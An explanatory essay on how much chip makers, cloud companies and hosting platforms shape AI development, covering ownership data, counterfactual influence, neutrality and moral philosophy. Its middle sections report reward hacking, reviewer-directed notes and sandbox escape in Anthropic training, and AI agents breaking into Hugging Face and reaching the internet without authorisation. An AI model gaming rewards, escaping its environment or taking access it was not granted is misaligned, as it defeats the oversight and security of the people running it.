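# How Much Compute and Infrastructure Providers Influence AI Development

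## What compute providers supply and what influence would mean

AI systems run on compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips housed by the thousand in data centres. Most organisations that build or use AI own few or none of these chips, so they depend on compute providers, the companies that supply chips, data-centre capacity or hosting for other organisations' AI. Even OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general AI models), rent nearly all the compute they use. Compute providers may change how AI turns out in the long run, or they may only supply what someone else would have supplied. Which of these is true depends partly on facts about this market and partly on what influence means.

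### From chip design to hosted models

The supply chain starts with chip designers, which sell processors but mostly leave the manufacturing to others. Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, chips that do many simple calculations at once) make up most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the three months to 25 October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. AMD sells a rival line. Google designs the TPU and Amazon designs Trainium for their own data centres, and Huawei's Ascend chips go mostly to customers in China. Buyers get hardware, increasingly as complete racks of linked processors.

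Designers buy finished, packaged processors from chip factories, a business dominated by TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC in turn needs photolithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the ones used for the most advanced chips (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, *Compute North vs. Compute South*, 2024). Designers also buy memory, and even Nvidia, the strongest seller in the chain, has to secure its supplies years ahead. Its commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, mainly because of multiyear memory contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

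Data-centre owners buy the chips, install them with power, cooling and networking, and then use them or rent them out. The largest are the hyperscalers: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, in most counts, Oracle. Meta, unlike the others, built its fleet for its own use. A cloud customer gets remote access to machines, by the hour or under a contract that runs for years, but never takes possession of the chips. The five hyperscalers made $230 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, more than double the figure of a year before, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Data-centre owners in this sense may not own the whole site. Oracle leases its data centres and spends mostly on the equipment inside them, and outside investors sometimes hold part of a site through a joint venture.

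Neoclouds are newer, smaller companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. CoreWeave is the largest, and Epoch AI also names Nebius, Nscale and Lambda among dozens of others. Their customers receive much the same service as a hyperscaler's cloud customers. The two groups also overlap because Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds and then rents it to its own customers. Neoclouds can get the latest hardware despite their smaller size. The filing summary *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026) lists CoreWeave and Nebius alongside Google, Microsoft and Oracle among the companies receiving Nvidia's newest racks.

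Hosting platforms are at the far end of the chain, where customers don't deal with machines at all. These platforms keep a finished model running and sell its outputs through an API (an interface through which one program calls on another), or they run code that customers submit. The hyperscalers' clouds host models from OpenAI and Anthropic, along with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Hugging Face, best known as a public library of open-weight models, is also a hosting platform, and Nvidia has agreed to buy it. Developers can lose some control at this layer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that when a cloud company runs a developer's model on its own machines, the developer may be unable to move that capacity to research.

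### Why training and inference need so many chips

Developers use compute in two main ways. One is training, the computation that sets or adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Training requires an enormous amount of arithmetic over a large body of text and other data, and developers spread it across many chips because it would otherwise take far too long. Meta used 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs to train its Llama 3 405B model in 2024. A job that occupies 16,000 chips for one month would occupy a single chip for more than 1,300 years. Final training runs account for only part of the compute developers use. Most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments.

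Inference is running a finished model to produce outputs. One answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but every request needs more, and OpenAI serves around a billion people. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development.

Memory is often the bottleneck in inference, because the chips must hold the model's parameters and a working record of each conversation, and must read both again for every fragment of text they produce. A large model does not fit on one chip, so several chips share it and exchange data constantly. Agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks in many steps, make this worse because their working records are so long. This is why Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, compares chips on memory and communication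 between chips as well as raw speed.

### Who owns the chips

In the fourth quarter of 2025, five hyperscalers owned 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI tracks, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. An earlier estimate in Epoch's newsletter gave about two-thirds, up from roughly 60%. Since the 2024 figure also changed, Epoch must have revised its past estimates, and the difference between two-thirds and 71% does not show a burst of buying. Google held about a quarter of the world total, mostly in its own TPUs, and Chinese companies held just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

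Epoch adds up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak speed at 8-bit operations, a low-precision kind of arithmetic common in AI, by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

The unit is convenient but somewhat crude, because it leaves out memory. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while 8-bit capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The choice of measure also changes how important a supplier looks. Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied half of peak 8-bit capacity but about 73% of the capacity for agents, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Li's index. The index is also limited because it describes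 what the hardware could do in principle. In a check with one real model, Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 delivered about half of the predicted output.

There are gaps in the ownership data too:

- The dataset covers chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, with weak coverage before 2023. The headline figures leave out chips that smugglers brought into China.
- Nvidia discloses what share of its sales goes to its largest customers as a group, but not company by company. Epoch fills in the split from analysts' estimates and capital spending, so the 71% is probably firmer than any one company's share of it.
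- A sizeable minority of chips falls under "Other", which mixes neoclouds, government-backed projects, ordinary businesses and research laboratories. Epoch has no full breakdown.
- The counts follow sales. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but with a delay of one quarter between sale and operation only about 16 million were running, and with two quarters about 12 million.

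The 71% figure is also a year old, and Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity more than triples annually. Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers grew 71% in the year to October 2026, while its sales to AI clouds, industry and other businesses grew 195%. This might mean the hyperscalers' share has peaked, but the evidence is weak because Nvidia's sales don't include the TPUs and Trainium chips that Google and Amazon build for themselves.

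### Who uses them

Epoch's ownership figures count rented chips under the cloud company that owns them. In September 2026, Epoch published separate estimates for the five best-resourced American frontier developers, covering all the compute they use for research, training and inference.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents, median) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
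|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta, its parent |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceXAI and its parent, SpaceX |

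Some of these numbers are much more reliable than others. OpenAI disclosed its total power capacity, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch converted that into chips. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending, was within a few per cent of the first. The figure for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. The memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year was about 42% of OpenAI's. Late growth and cheaper chips could explain the difference, but nobody outside the companies knows whether they do.

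Google appears to own far more compute than its AI laboratory, DeepMind, uses. It owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which Epoch thinks about 3.4 million were running. Google's finance chief has said the cloud business gets around half of the company's AI compute. Epoch guesses that work for DeepMind took 35% of the cloud half (largely businesses using DeepMind's Gemini models) and 57% of the internal half. DeepMind's share would then be 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46, or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The rest went to outside customers, including Anthropic, and to uses such as choosing advertisements. Google has the most compute of any company in the world, but it may have given DeepMind less than OpenAI was renting.

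Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI using 10% to 15%. Their share is probably rising. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You).

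A provider's share of the world's compute can overstate or understate its influence over developers. If a provider withdrew, a developer would lose whatever share of its own compute that provider supplied. Amazon's Trainium2 chips made up perhaps half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 (Epoch's range is 35% to 70%), so Anthropic depended on Amazon much more than Amazon's world ranking would suggest. Meta owned many chips but kept them for itself, so it had no outside developers to influence by supplying compute.

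### What influence would mean

A provider might influence at least four things: the pace of AI progress, which developers lead, which uses are possible, and how developers are governed. Evidence about one is often poor evidence about another. The pace of progress is how quickly the most capable systems improve, whoever builds them. TSMC and the memory manufacturers seem best placed to affect it, because nearly every developer depends on their output. A cloud company affects which developers lead whenever it gives compute to one customer over another, or to its own laboratory over both. Which uses are possible depends more on hosting platforms, which can decline to run particular models or serve particular customers. Governance covers what rules developers follow and who can check. Lehdonvirta and colleagues describe data centres as a place where regulators could require compliance checks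 before a developer's data and algorithms go in, so that the provider would be enforcing someone else's policy. A provider could also write its own conditions into a contract.

For each of the four, the size of a provider's influence is the difference between what happens if the provider acts and what would have happened if it had not (the counterfactual difference). Suppose a cloud company refuses to rent a developer 100,000 H100-equivalents, and other companies supply 90,000 instead. The counterfactual difference for that developer is 10,000. In general, if a provider withholds an amount W and others replace a fraction r of it (the replacement share), the difference is W × (1 − r).

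Even that applies only to the developer that was refused. The cloud company will presumably rent the chips to someone else, so the refusal could help a rival while having almost no effect on the world's total compute, and so on the pace of progress. People discussing whether a provider "makes a difference" can misunderstand each other if they don't say what it makes a difference to.

Leverage, by contrast, is the power to extract concessions by threatening to withhold supply. It depends on how much the developer would lose before it found a replacement, and on whether the developer believes the threat, given that the provider would lose a customer by carrying it out. If a developer could replace a supplier completely, but only after nine months, the supplier's departure might change very little about AI over ten years. The developer might still accept onerous terms to avoid those nine months,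 and the threat would then have changed its conduct even though the supplier withheld nothing. Conversely, a factory that expands its output may speed up the whole field without threatening anyone.

There are three main views on how much providers matter. The first is that any one provider changes little, because rival suppliers and the developers' own money would bring about nearly the same outcome without it. The second is that each provider makes a small but real contribution, and that enough of these add up to something that matters. The third is that a few suppliers hold real power over developers, who could not replace them quickly. The first two views concern how different the outcome would be without a provider, while the third concerns its power over developers. A company could therefore have considerable power over its customers this year and still have little effect on how AI develops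 in the long run.

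## The view that providers change little

People who think compute providers change little are claiming only that no single supplier's decision to sell or refuse makes much difference in the long run. They can still accept that compute matters, since a developer with no chips can't train anything.

The argument has four premises. A refused customer can buy elsewhere. Large customers protect themselves by using several suppliers and building their own capacity. Developers, not suppliers, choose how a model is trained and released. Compute is general-purpose, so a supplier can't favour good uses just by selling more of it.

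### Buying elsewhere

In August 2026, Anthropic agreed to buy $10 billion of computing over six years from Volta, a newly launched cloud company, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*. If a company that new can sell compute to a frontier developer, the possible suppliers include more than the hyperscalers. Anthropic has signed dozens of such contracts, some with former cryptocurrency miners that already had land and power, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource*. Anthropic will now consider sites as small as 50 megawatts.

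OpenAI has also found new cloud providers. It once had to run all its training and inference on Microsoft's cloud, but it renegotiated that contract in 2025 and has since made deals with Amazon, Oracle, CoreWeave and Google, according to Built In's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure*.

In all these cases, though, rich customers were adding suppliers, and none had just lost one. The cases also took place during a shortage. Tom Brown, who runs compute at Anthropic, called it "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress" in September 2026. dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) relays reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly regard Anthropic as a competitor, and that it is struggling to get enough capacity from them. When Anthropic ran short in 2025, it limited free use of its products and raised some prices.

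The premise is much more plausible over several years than over several months. During a shortage, one customer's replacement chips may also leave another customer with fewer. Cases in which a provider refused someone are a better test of the premise than a list of new contracts.

Commentators also disagree about how much small customers depend on providers. Deepak Dhanak, an executive at the coding company Rocket, told Financial Express that a firm able to switch easily between Azure, Google and AWS has "no dependency" and can make the three compete on price. Gaurav Parab, an analyst at NelsonHall, thinks startups are becoming more dependent on a few platforms that control both the leading models and the compute.

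### Spreading the work

A developer that uses several suppliers depends less on any one of them. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had committed about $895 billion to compute and infrastructure. The Indian Express lists $121.3 billion for Google, $120.5 billion for SpaceX, $110 billion for Amazon, $44.9 billion for Microsoft, and $50 billion and $41.3 billion for the neoclouds Fluidstack and Lambda. If the total includes all of these, the largest is under 14% of it.

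Contracts with several suppliers are of limited use if the software only runs well on one supplier's chips. Anthropic has therefore written software that divides its work among Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. It has also started Anthropic Direct, a programme in which partners supply the land and power and run the data centres, while Anthropic leases the capacity and buys some of the chips and cooling equipment itself. The stated aim is to depend less on suppliers that also compete with it.

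OpenAI has moved the other way and now prefers leasing to building its own data centres, Tom's Hardware reports. At a site in Norway, Microsoft took over the lease, and OpenAI will rent from Microsoft instead of dealing directly with Nscale, the site's developer. This suggests that large developers don't always want to own more of their infrastructure, even when they can raise enormous sums.

Future commitments are also little guide to what would happen if a supplier left now, given how heavily Anthropic relied on Amazon's chips at the end of 2025. The premise works reasonably well for cloud companies but badly for Nvidia or TSMC, because a developer that uses several clouds still depends on the companies further up the supply chain. SpaceX rents out Nvidia GPUs, and TSMC makes most of the advanced chips that any cloud company could offer. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes Anthropic's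 warning to investors about this reliance on Taiwan.

### What the developer decides

Even an irreplaceable supplier would not design the model. The developer chooses the training data, the objectives, the safeguards and usually the release date. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives several examples from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing well. The tasks, with their surroundings and scoring rules, are called environments.

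In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, a model in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that didn't mention a reviewer. The model was also earning a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier saved copy. In April it froze changes to its training environments for roughly a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults, such as tasks the model could pass by cheating.

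Anthropic then tested how much these choices matter. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which it could cheat. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. The same model before this training behaved far better, as did several of Anthropic's public models. Much the same hardware could have produced either result. But Anthropic ran the experiment on its own models, and another language model simulated the systems under attack, so the results don't show how often such behaviour would occur in the real world.

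A supplier has no comparable way to improve a model through the chips themselves. The same processors can train a model to refuse dangerous requests or to comply with them. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst who writes Stratechery, describes public clouds as sellers of "universal primitives at scale", meaning basic computing services that customers can use for almost anything. Reserving compute for safety research doesn't fully solve the problem, because the developer can then move its other chips from safety to something else.

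Safeguards use compute, so extra supply could help with them. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors. But the same supply would also make every other use of compute cheaper, so selling more to everyone is a poor way to favour good uses. A supplier can still choose its customers, and it might do better by selling first to the developers with the best safeguards.

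Developers also have less control over release dates than over design. Anthropic itself decided in April 2026 not to release Mythos publicly because of its hacking abilities, according to Gizmodo. But OpenAI had to stagger the launch of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 because, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said, the company had "run out of GPUs". Suppliers can cause a delay like this without intending to.

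### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI immediately paused inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). That run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI also delayed parts of the development and release of GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship, and limited access to the model's advanced hacking abilities, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

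Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Nolan (2026), writing in Fortune, called it the second of the leading laboratories to reveal such a pause. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October after a security overhaul, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

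Neither developer says that a compute supplier ordered, requested or enforced any of this. A White House official said that OpenAI "voluntarily informed" the government of its plan to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Hugging Face, a hosting platform, is the only provider with a clear part in these events. The attack on it prompted OpenAI's first pause, but Hugging Face didn't decide how OpenAI responded.

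The pauses are good evidence that developers can slow themselves down, and OpenAI reported that pausing caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". They are weaker evidence that suppliers couldn't have slowed developers down, because no supplier is known to have tried, and private pressure from a large supplier might never appear in a developer's public account.

Developers don't always decide freely, either. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause training unilaterally, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets its prospectus to mean that it won't slow frontier development unless the whole industry does. In summer 2026, a government order required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its top models. According to an executive quoted in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026), the only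 way to comply in time was to switch the models off for everyone. Competitors and governments therefore constrain developers, but the pauses don't show that suppliers do.

### How far a lost supplier sets a developer back

Rapid growth gives this view some further support. Suppose a developer's compute grows by a factor g each year, and it permanently loses a share s. It keeps 1 − s of what it would have had, and needs some extra time, d years, to grow back to the level it would otherwise have reached. So (1 − s) × g^d = 1, which gives:

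d = ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln(g)

If the developer loses a quarter of its compute and triples what remains every year, d is 0.288/1.099, or 0.262 years, which is about 3.1 months. The developer stays that far behind its old schedule but doesn't fall further behind over time.

| Share of compute lost | Delay if compute triples yearly | Delay if it doubles yearly | Delay if it grows 50% yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
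| 10% | 1.2 months | 1.8 months | 3.1 months |
| 25% | 3.1 months | 5.0 months | 8.5 months |
| 50% | 7.6 months | 12.0 months | 20.5 months |

Recent growth in AI compute worldwide has been close to a tripling. Anthropic reportedly aims to double its power capacity from more than 3.5 gigawatts in 2026. Its computing capacity should grow faster, because newer chips do more with each watt. If growth slowed, though, losing the same supplier would delay a developer much longer.

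The share s should count only the compute that the developer fails to replace, so a developer that loses a quarter of its compute and replaces 60% of that loss is delayed by 1.2 months. The formula can also roughly compare losing a supplier with pausing work. At the tripling rate, a complete two-week stop would delay a developer about as much as permanently losing 4% of its compute. OpenAI's two-week pause covered only part of its work, so the equivalent loss would presumably be smaller.

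The formula leaves out several things, some of which could make the real delay much longer. The most obvious is losing compute in the middle of a training run. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at a single Stargate site, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Suppose a developer lost a site like that, and it held 10% of the developer's compute. The formula gives a delay of 1.2 months, but if the developer needed four months to free up or rent another suitable site, the model would be about four months late. A saved copy of the model would preserve the work already done, but the developer would still need somewhere to continue training.

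The formula also takes g as fixed. A developer that loses compute may have to turn away paying customers, which leaves it less money for new chips and slows its growth. But it can protect its most important work by cutting free services or less promising experiments, and efficiency gains could make up some of the loss. Even if the formula is correct, it only estimates the delay to one developer's compute, which may barely affect the pace of the whole field.

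### Whether suppliers ought to stay neutral

A separate view is that infrastructure companies shouldn't try to influence what their customers do, whether or not they could. Its best-known defences come from arguments over online speech.

Cloudflare protects websites from attack and also hosts some of them. In *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach*, published in August 2022, its chief executive Matthew Prince and Alissa Starzak argued that the company lacked the "political legitimacy" to decide what stays online. They compared its security services to a telephone company, which doesn't cut off customers for saying bigoted things. Cloudflare had dropped a neo-Nazi site in 2017 and the forum 8chan in 2019. After each decision, authoritarian governments asked it far more often to drop human rights organisations, often quoting its own justification.

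Later that year, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and 56 other organisations told infrastructure companies not to police content, with rare exceptions. Their statement, *Protect the Stack*, adds that these companies' tools are too imprecise. Twitter can block one post, while Amazon's cloud can only cut off a whole site or account. Similarly, a cloud company that objected to one use of a model serving thousands of businesses would have to cut off the model for all of them.

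Thompson had reached a similar position in *Moderation in Infrastructure* (2021), after interviewing the heads of Stripe, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Cloudflare. He thinks companies deeper in the internet's infrastructure should judge content more by legality alone, and should commit to predictable procedures before a crisis. But Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told him that Microsoft would still ask whether an Azure customer had a reasonable system for moderating content, and would not want to host a customer that refused to have one. The equivalent for AI would be to check that a developer has adequate safeguards without judging each training run.

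Critics reply that staying neutral is also a choice that has effects. Spamhaus, which tracks spam and other online abuse, complains that Cloudflare's policy leaves its services open to phishing sites and sellers of cyberattacks. Among sites registered through one domain registrar, every one that Spamhaus had seen using Cloudflare's nameservers was linked to phishing. A compute provider that serves any lawful customer likewise helps whichever customers come to it. In a shortage it can't serve them all, so it has to choose between them, whether by selling to the highest bidder or in some other way.

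The comparison with telephone companies is also weaker for compute, because a cloud company running a customer's training job is much more like a hosting service than a telephone line. Prince and Starzak defended neutrality for security services, but Cloudflare's hosting rules let it remove active malware and other harmful material.

There is also some tension between saying that suppliers change little and saying that they have a strong duty to stay neutral. If a refused customer can easily go elsewhere, a refusal does the customer little harm. Under public pressure, Cloudflare blocked the harassment forum Kiwi Farms days after defending its own neutrality, but the forum came back with a free bot-detection tool and slightly slower pages. EFF (2022) concluded that Cloudflare hadn't really been essential infrastructure in that case, and that the duty of neutrality belongs to services with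 no realistic alternative. By that standard, the duty is strongest for the suppliers with the most power over their customers. Refusing customers may still be unwise, since refusals led to the requests from authoritarian governments.

### Which premises are empirical

Contracts, shortages and past refusals can provide evidence on whether and how quickly refused customers find other suppliers, how much a developer gains by spreading its work among suppliers, and who actually decides on its training and releases. It is a technical fact that the same chips can serve good and bad uses, but how much a supplier could achieve by choosing its customers is an empirical question. Neutrality is mainly a question of who ought to have the power to decide, though some of the arguments for it, such as Cloudflare's about authoritarian governments, also depend on evidence.

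## The view that small contributions add up

People who hold this view accept that most compute providers make only a small difference, but they think it's a mistake to treat small differences as zero. A supplier with a thousandth of the market might account for a thousandth of AI's total effect, which could still be very large. Moral philosophers have argued for decades about whether this reasoning works, mostly using examples such as pollution, voting and buying meat.

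### Beans, miners and market shares

In a 1975 paper called *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined 100 bandits raiding a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch, each with a plate of 100 baked beans. In the first raid, each bandit eats one villager's lunch. In the second, each takes one bean from every plate. Nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013), but the villagers have lost all 10,000 beans, as they did in the first raid.

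Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice should count as a fraction of a noticeable one. Each bandit took 100 beans in total, so each is responsible for taking one lunch. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), course notes on the paper, also describes what Glover called a "size illusion". Someone sees that a donation won't end a famine and concludes that it won't help anyone, though it may save a life. Similarly, a cloud company that stops one customer's cyberattack on a hospital hardly changes the course of AI, but it makes a large difference to the patients.

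Glover can assign each bandit a fraction of the harm because any bean a bandit left would have stayed on the plate. If the other bandits would have eaten it, one bandit staying at home would not have left anyone with more to eat.

Parfit (1984) showed in *Reasons and Persons* that dividing credit into shares can badly mislead in such cases. A flood threatens 100 trapped miners, and four people can save them by standing on a platform to raise a lift. A fifth person joins in. If the five divide the credit equally, each has saved 20 lives, which looks better than the ten people the fifth could have saved elsewhere. But the other four would have saved the miners anyway, so the fifth saves no one by joining, and the ten people elsewhere die. In another version, there are only four possible rescuers and the lift needs all of them, so each person's help makes a difference of 100 lives.

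The compute supply chain includes some companies that are each indispensable and others that can replace one another. Suppose a 100-megawatt site needs chips from the only suitable designer, made by the only suitable factory, and power from the only local utility. If any one of them refused, the site wouldn't open. Each company's counterfactual difference is therefore 100 megawatts, and the three differences add up to 300. Suppose instead that any of five cloud companies could host a customer's 100 megawatts. If one refused, the customer could use another, so the five differences add up to zero, even though the customer would lose all 100 megawatts if all five refused.

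The differences that individual suppliers make to the supply of AI compute don't have to add up to the total supply. Google may own about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but the world would not necessarily have had a quarter less without Google.

### The threshold calculation

A supplier or customer may also be so small that its decision seems to have no effect. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, replied with the example of a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases don't change the order. But a shopper who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the butcher to order another crate, so the expected effect is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken. Crate size doesn't matter, because a larger crate makes the chance smaller and the effect larger in the same proportion.

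For compute, suppose a data-centre owner builds in blocks of 100 megawatts, adding a block each time total demand rises by another 100. A megawatt is a substantial amount of computing. OpenAI's figures for the end of 2025 imply that one megawatt ran roughly 900 H100-equivalents. One extra megawatt of demand will usually change nothing, but if the customer has no idea how close demand is to the next block, the sum is the same as the butcher's:

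1% chance × 100 megawatts = 1 megawatt

The calculation also applies to supply. A developer might need 100 megawatts in one place before it can start a training run. An extra megawatt of power or cooling equipment then has a 1% chance of completing the 100 megawatts, and otherwise sits idle.

It doesn't matter which customer comes last. If demand ends the year at exactly 1,200 megawatts, removing any one customer's megawatt would have prevented the twelfth block from being built. If demand ends at 1,267, removing one would have made no difference to the number of blocks. Kagan accepts that someone who knew the total in advance, and knew it was well away from a threshold, would have no reason of this kind to hold back.

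Very small chances can matter when the stakes are large. Parfit used an estimate that one voter in a large, closely contested American state has about a one in 100 million chance of deciding a presidential election. The country then had about 200 million people, so the expected benefit of voting for the better candidate was twice the average benefit to each American of that candidate winning, minus the burden of voting. If compute affects how safely or quickly AI develops, a similar calculation could give even a small supplier a reason to care about its contribution.

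Some effects of compute may be gradual, with no threshold at which one more chip makes a model perceptibly better. Kagan argues that a series of changes can't all be imperceptible if the end differs noticeably from the beginning. He imagines a torture machine with 1,000 switches, each adding a tiny amount of current. The victim says he is in no pain when all the switches are off and in pain when all are on, so at some point one more switch must change his answer. Other philosophers dispute whether every case has such a threshold, but data centres, power connections and factories come in large units, so the threshold calculation fits them fairly well.

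### How slack changes the sum

The 1% chance is the weak point in this argument. In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) describes Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. By Kagan's reasoning, each buyer has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 more shirts to be printed, or one shirt on average. But given his sales history, Richard will almost certainly not sell exactly 18,001 shirts, so the expected effect of buying one is close to zero. Budolfson thinks real supply chains have similar slack at every stage.

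In the compute example, the effect of slack depends on how much demand the provider expects. Suppose its forecast is a bell curve centered on 1,000 megawatts, with a standard deviation of 20 megawatts. The provider has already committed to its existing capacity and will build one more 100-megawatt block only if demand passes a fixed trigger. The chance that one megawatt of demand changes the decision is roughly the height of the bell curve at that trigger.

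| Demand that triggers a new block | Chance that one megawatt tips it | Expected effect of one megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MW | 2.0% | 2.0 MW |
| 1,020 MW | 1.2% | 1.2 MW |
| 1,040 MW | 0.27% | 0.27 MW |
| 1,060 MW | 0.022% | 0.022 MW |

With 60 megawatts of slack, the expected effect is about one forty-fifth of the original answer. With no slack, it is twice the original answer, because demand is then most likely to fall near the trigger. A customer who does not know where the trigger is would average over all its possible positions and get about one megawatt again. Kagan's calculation is therefore right for that customer, but it can be badly wrong for one who knows more about the trigger's position.

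Budolfson stresses that the reliability of slack matters more than its size. In the example, if the provider's forecasts were three times less accurate, the same 60 megawatts of slack would leave an expected effect of 0.4 megawatts instead of 0.022. He also points out that some producers hardly respond to demand. American ranchers who lease public grazing land tend to keep as many cattle as their permits allow, whatever the price of beef. A data-centre owner with a limited grid connection might likewise build everything the connection can support, with or without one more customer.

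This objection is much weaker for large customers. Budolfson's consumers buy one chicken or one shirt, while frontier developers sign contracts for entire sites. In the example with 60 megawatts of slack, the expected effect is only about 0.5 megawatts for a 10-megawatt customer, but 31 megawatts for a 50-megawatt customer and 98 for a 100-megawatt customer. The puzzle about tiny contributions therefore applies far more to parts suppliers, small cloud companies and ordinary customers than to OpenAI or Nvidia.

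Spare capacity may also delay an effect without removing it. A provider that always keeps 6% of its capacity spare will plan a slightly larger reserve after a year of higher demand. During a shortage like that of 2026, there may be little spare capacity, although an extra order may then only displace another buyer's. How much a small contribution matters therefore depends on how companies plan, and dividing the total effect by the number of participants is only a fallback for someone who lacks that information.

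### Helping without making a difference

Where slack does make the chance negligible, we face a problem that Fanciullo describes in *What Is the Point of Helping?*: if nobody's act makes a difference, everyone can follow their own reasons and together bring about something bad. In *The Problem of Collective Impact*, Nefsky (2016) thinks the mistake is to assume that an act can be useful only if it makes a difference.

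Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, uses an example from Parfit to separate contributions that make progress towards an outcome from contributions that are superfluous. Ten thousand people are suffering from thirst in a desert. Another ten thousand each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart to be shared equally among the thirsty. Each pint gives each thirsty person one extra drop, too little to feel.

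On her account, a contribution can help while the outcome is still open. It must be possible for the outcome to fail because too few people act, and also for it to happen partly because enough people do. If a small data-centre owner refuses to host a developer with almost no security while several other owners are undecided, the refusal could help keep the developer offline, even if no single refusal is decisive. If a larger company has already contracted to supply everything the developer needs, the refusal can't help, so the owner no longer has this reason to refuse.

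That makes the account less useful to people who want suppliers to refuse work, because disputes about compute are often over whether someone else is certain to supply it. The account also doesn't measure how much a refusal helps, so a supplier that would lose $10 million by refusing can't use it to judge whether the benefit is worth the loss. The reason to refuse presumably gets weaker as the outcome gets closer to being settled.

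Other philosophers say a person should contribute in order to take part in a worthwhile project, or to show support for it. Nefsky replies that someone could show support for the thirsty people just as well by holding up a banner and keeping the water. By the same logic, a supplier that only wanted to express disapproval of a developer could publish a statement and still take the contract.

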